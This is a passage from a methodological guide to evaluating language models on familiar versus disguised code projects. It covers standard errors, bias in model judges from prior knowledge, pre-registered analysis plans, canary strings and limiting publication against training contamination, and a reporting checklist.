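Many published results ignore such groupings. Miller found that taking them into account more than tripled the standard error on one reading test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports Messing's finding that the standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40% to 60% too small. *GYROval* notes that the usual adjustment for groups is itself too small with fewer than about 50 groups, so software that applies it does not fully solve the problem.

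### Model judges that know the project

A model that grades answers may also have prior knowledge of the project. For example, if the test changes a CPython cache limit from 256 to 640, a grading model that has memorised the original value may reject a correct answer.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested this on general-knowledge questions. They replaced the reference answers with false ones and asked 13 models to judge only whether an answer matched the reference. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 8 to 49 points, depending on the questions and the kind of replacement. The judges' main error was rejecting answers that matched the false reference. Stronger instructions reduced GPT-4o's loss on one set of questions from 37 points to 23, but asking it to reason step by step sometimes increased the loss.

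GPT-5 lost less than 3 points in Lee and colleagues' study, so newer judges may be much better at this. That result is better evidence about newer judges than *Task Matters* (2025), which suggests that the problem could grow as models improve. The direct evidence in *Task Matters* is a study of 50 examples in which GPT-4o favoured its own knowledge, and its concern about newer models comes from how GPT-5.2 answered questions rather than how it graded them. Neither study tested questions about code.

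Bias from the judge's own knowledge of a project doesn't cancel out in the full design. If a judge recognizes Django in the original answers and gives credit for details missing from the reference, it raises only the known project's original score. The difference-in-differences calculation would then attribute the judge's knowledge to the model.

A program can grade answers such as numbers and file paths without a judge. For other answers, the tester can check the judge on about 50 questions by writing two answers to each, one that matches the edited code and one that matches the original. The judge should accept the first and reject the second every time.

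People should also grade a sample from every condition. Alebachew and colleagues had two engineers grade 30 answers and found that they largely agreed with the model judge, but a mixed sample this small could easily miss a bias that affects only one condition. The same model must judge every condition, because models can differ in strictness. In the same study, Claude gave its own answers to questions about the projects an average of 5.88 out of 10, while GPT-4o gave those answers 7.21.

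### Fixing the analysis in advance

A test with eight conditions and several models allows many comparisons, and some will look significant by chance. With 12 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 46%. *MathConstruct* (2025), a test of mathematical reasoning, compared 12 models' scores on original and reworded problems. One model, o1-mini, scored 4.0 ± 3.6 points lower on the reworded problems, a possible sign of memorization, but the difference was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for the number of models tested.

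Before running the main test, the tester should write a dated plan that sets out the main comparison, the numbers of projects, questions and runs, and the rules for dropping questions and scoring refusals. Other comparisons are still worth reporting, but as exploratory results, which is how Khatri reports the slow test suite.

The plan should also specify the largest effect that would be too small to matter. If that is 5 points, the whole interval has to lie between −5 and 5 to support a claim that familiarity made no meaningful difference. An interval of −2 to 22 does not support that claim, even though it includes zero. Khatri uses this approach to conclude that context files change success by less than 10 points for Claude and 15 for Codex. But these limits are based on 15 and 17 tasks, most of which the agents always passed or always failed, so they are probably too narrow.

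The tester can check the whole procedure by running the original version twice and analysing the second set of results as if it came from a disguised version. The estimated effect should be close to zero.

### Publishing a test without contaminating future models

Once a test is public, future models may train on it. As a precaution, the tester can put a canary string, which is a long random code, in every file of the test. Model developers can then search their training data for the string and remove the files that contain it. If a model completes the string from its first few characters, the string was in its training data.

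Canary strings work only if developers look for them and copies of the test keep them. Someone who posts a single question on a forum will probably leave the string out. A model could also learn the string from a web page that discusses the test without including its questions, and a model that can't complete the string may still have seen the questions. Using a different string for each batch of questions shows which batch leaked. The tester should remove the strings before running the test, since they would reveal to the model that it is being tested.

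Limiting what becomes public gives better protection. The tester can publish a small sample that shows the format and keep the other questions, the answers and the list of disguised names secret. Publishing a cryptographic hash of the secret files (a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters them) lets the tester prove later that the files are unchanged. If other researchers need the full test, sharing it in a password-protected archive keeps web crawlers from collecting the text, but doesn't stop people from reposting it.

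Disguised and reworded versions need the same protection. Xiao and Cheng examined eight models trained on paraphrased test questions. Comparing performance on the original and paraphrased questions did not detect this training in any of the eight, because the models did better on the paraphrases. Comparing the paraphrases with newly written questions did detect it.

Secrecy also makes a test harder for others to check. One compromise is to publish the questions in batches, as Monteiro and colleagues did with their invented documents, and to record which companies have received each batch.

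### Reporting checklist

A report should include:

- the exact model version and settings, its training cutoff with the source for that date, and the dates of the runs
- the commit of each project, when the answers to the questions first became public, and how the tester made and checked any disguise or edit
- the tools and files available to the model, and the network and version-history settings
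- no-code scores for every project and form, with refusals and the score expected from guessing
- how the tester chose and matched the unknown projects and checked that they were unknown, with the results of every control, including any that failed
- the judge model and its prompt, and how often it disagreed with people in each condition
- the number of projects, questions and runs, the questions dropped and the reasons, and whether the margins of error cover other projects or only other questions
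- the dated analysis plan and any departures from it
- which parts of the test are public, since when, and which companies have received the rest
- item-level results, meaning the score for every question in every condition and run, with the project it belongs to.

For a secret test, the item-level results can use code numbers in place of the questions. Without item-level results, readers can't tell how many answers changed between conditions, so they can't check the margins of error or reanalyse the results by project.
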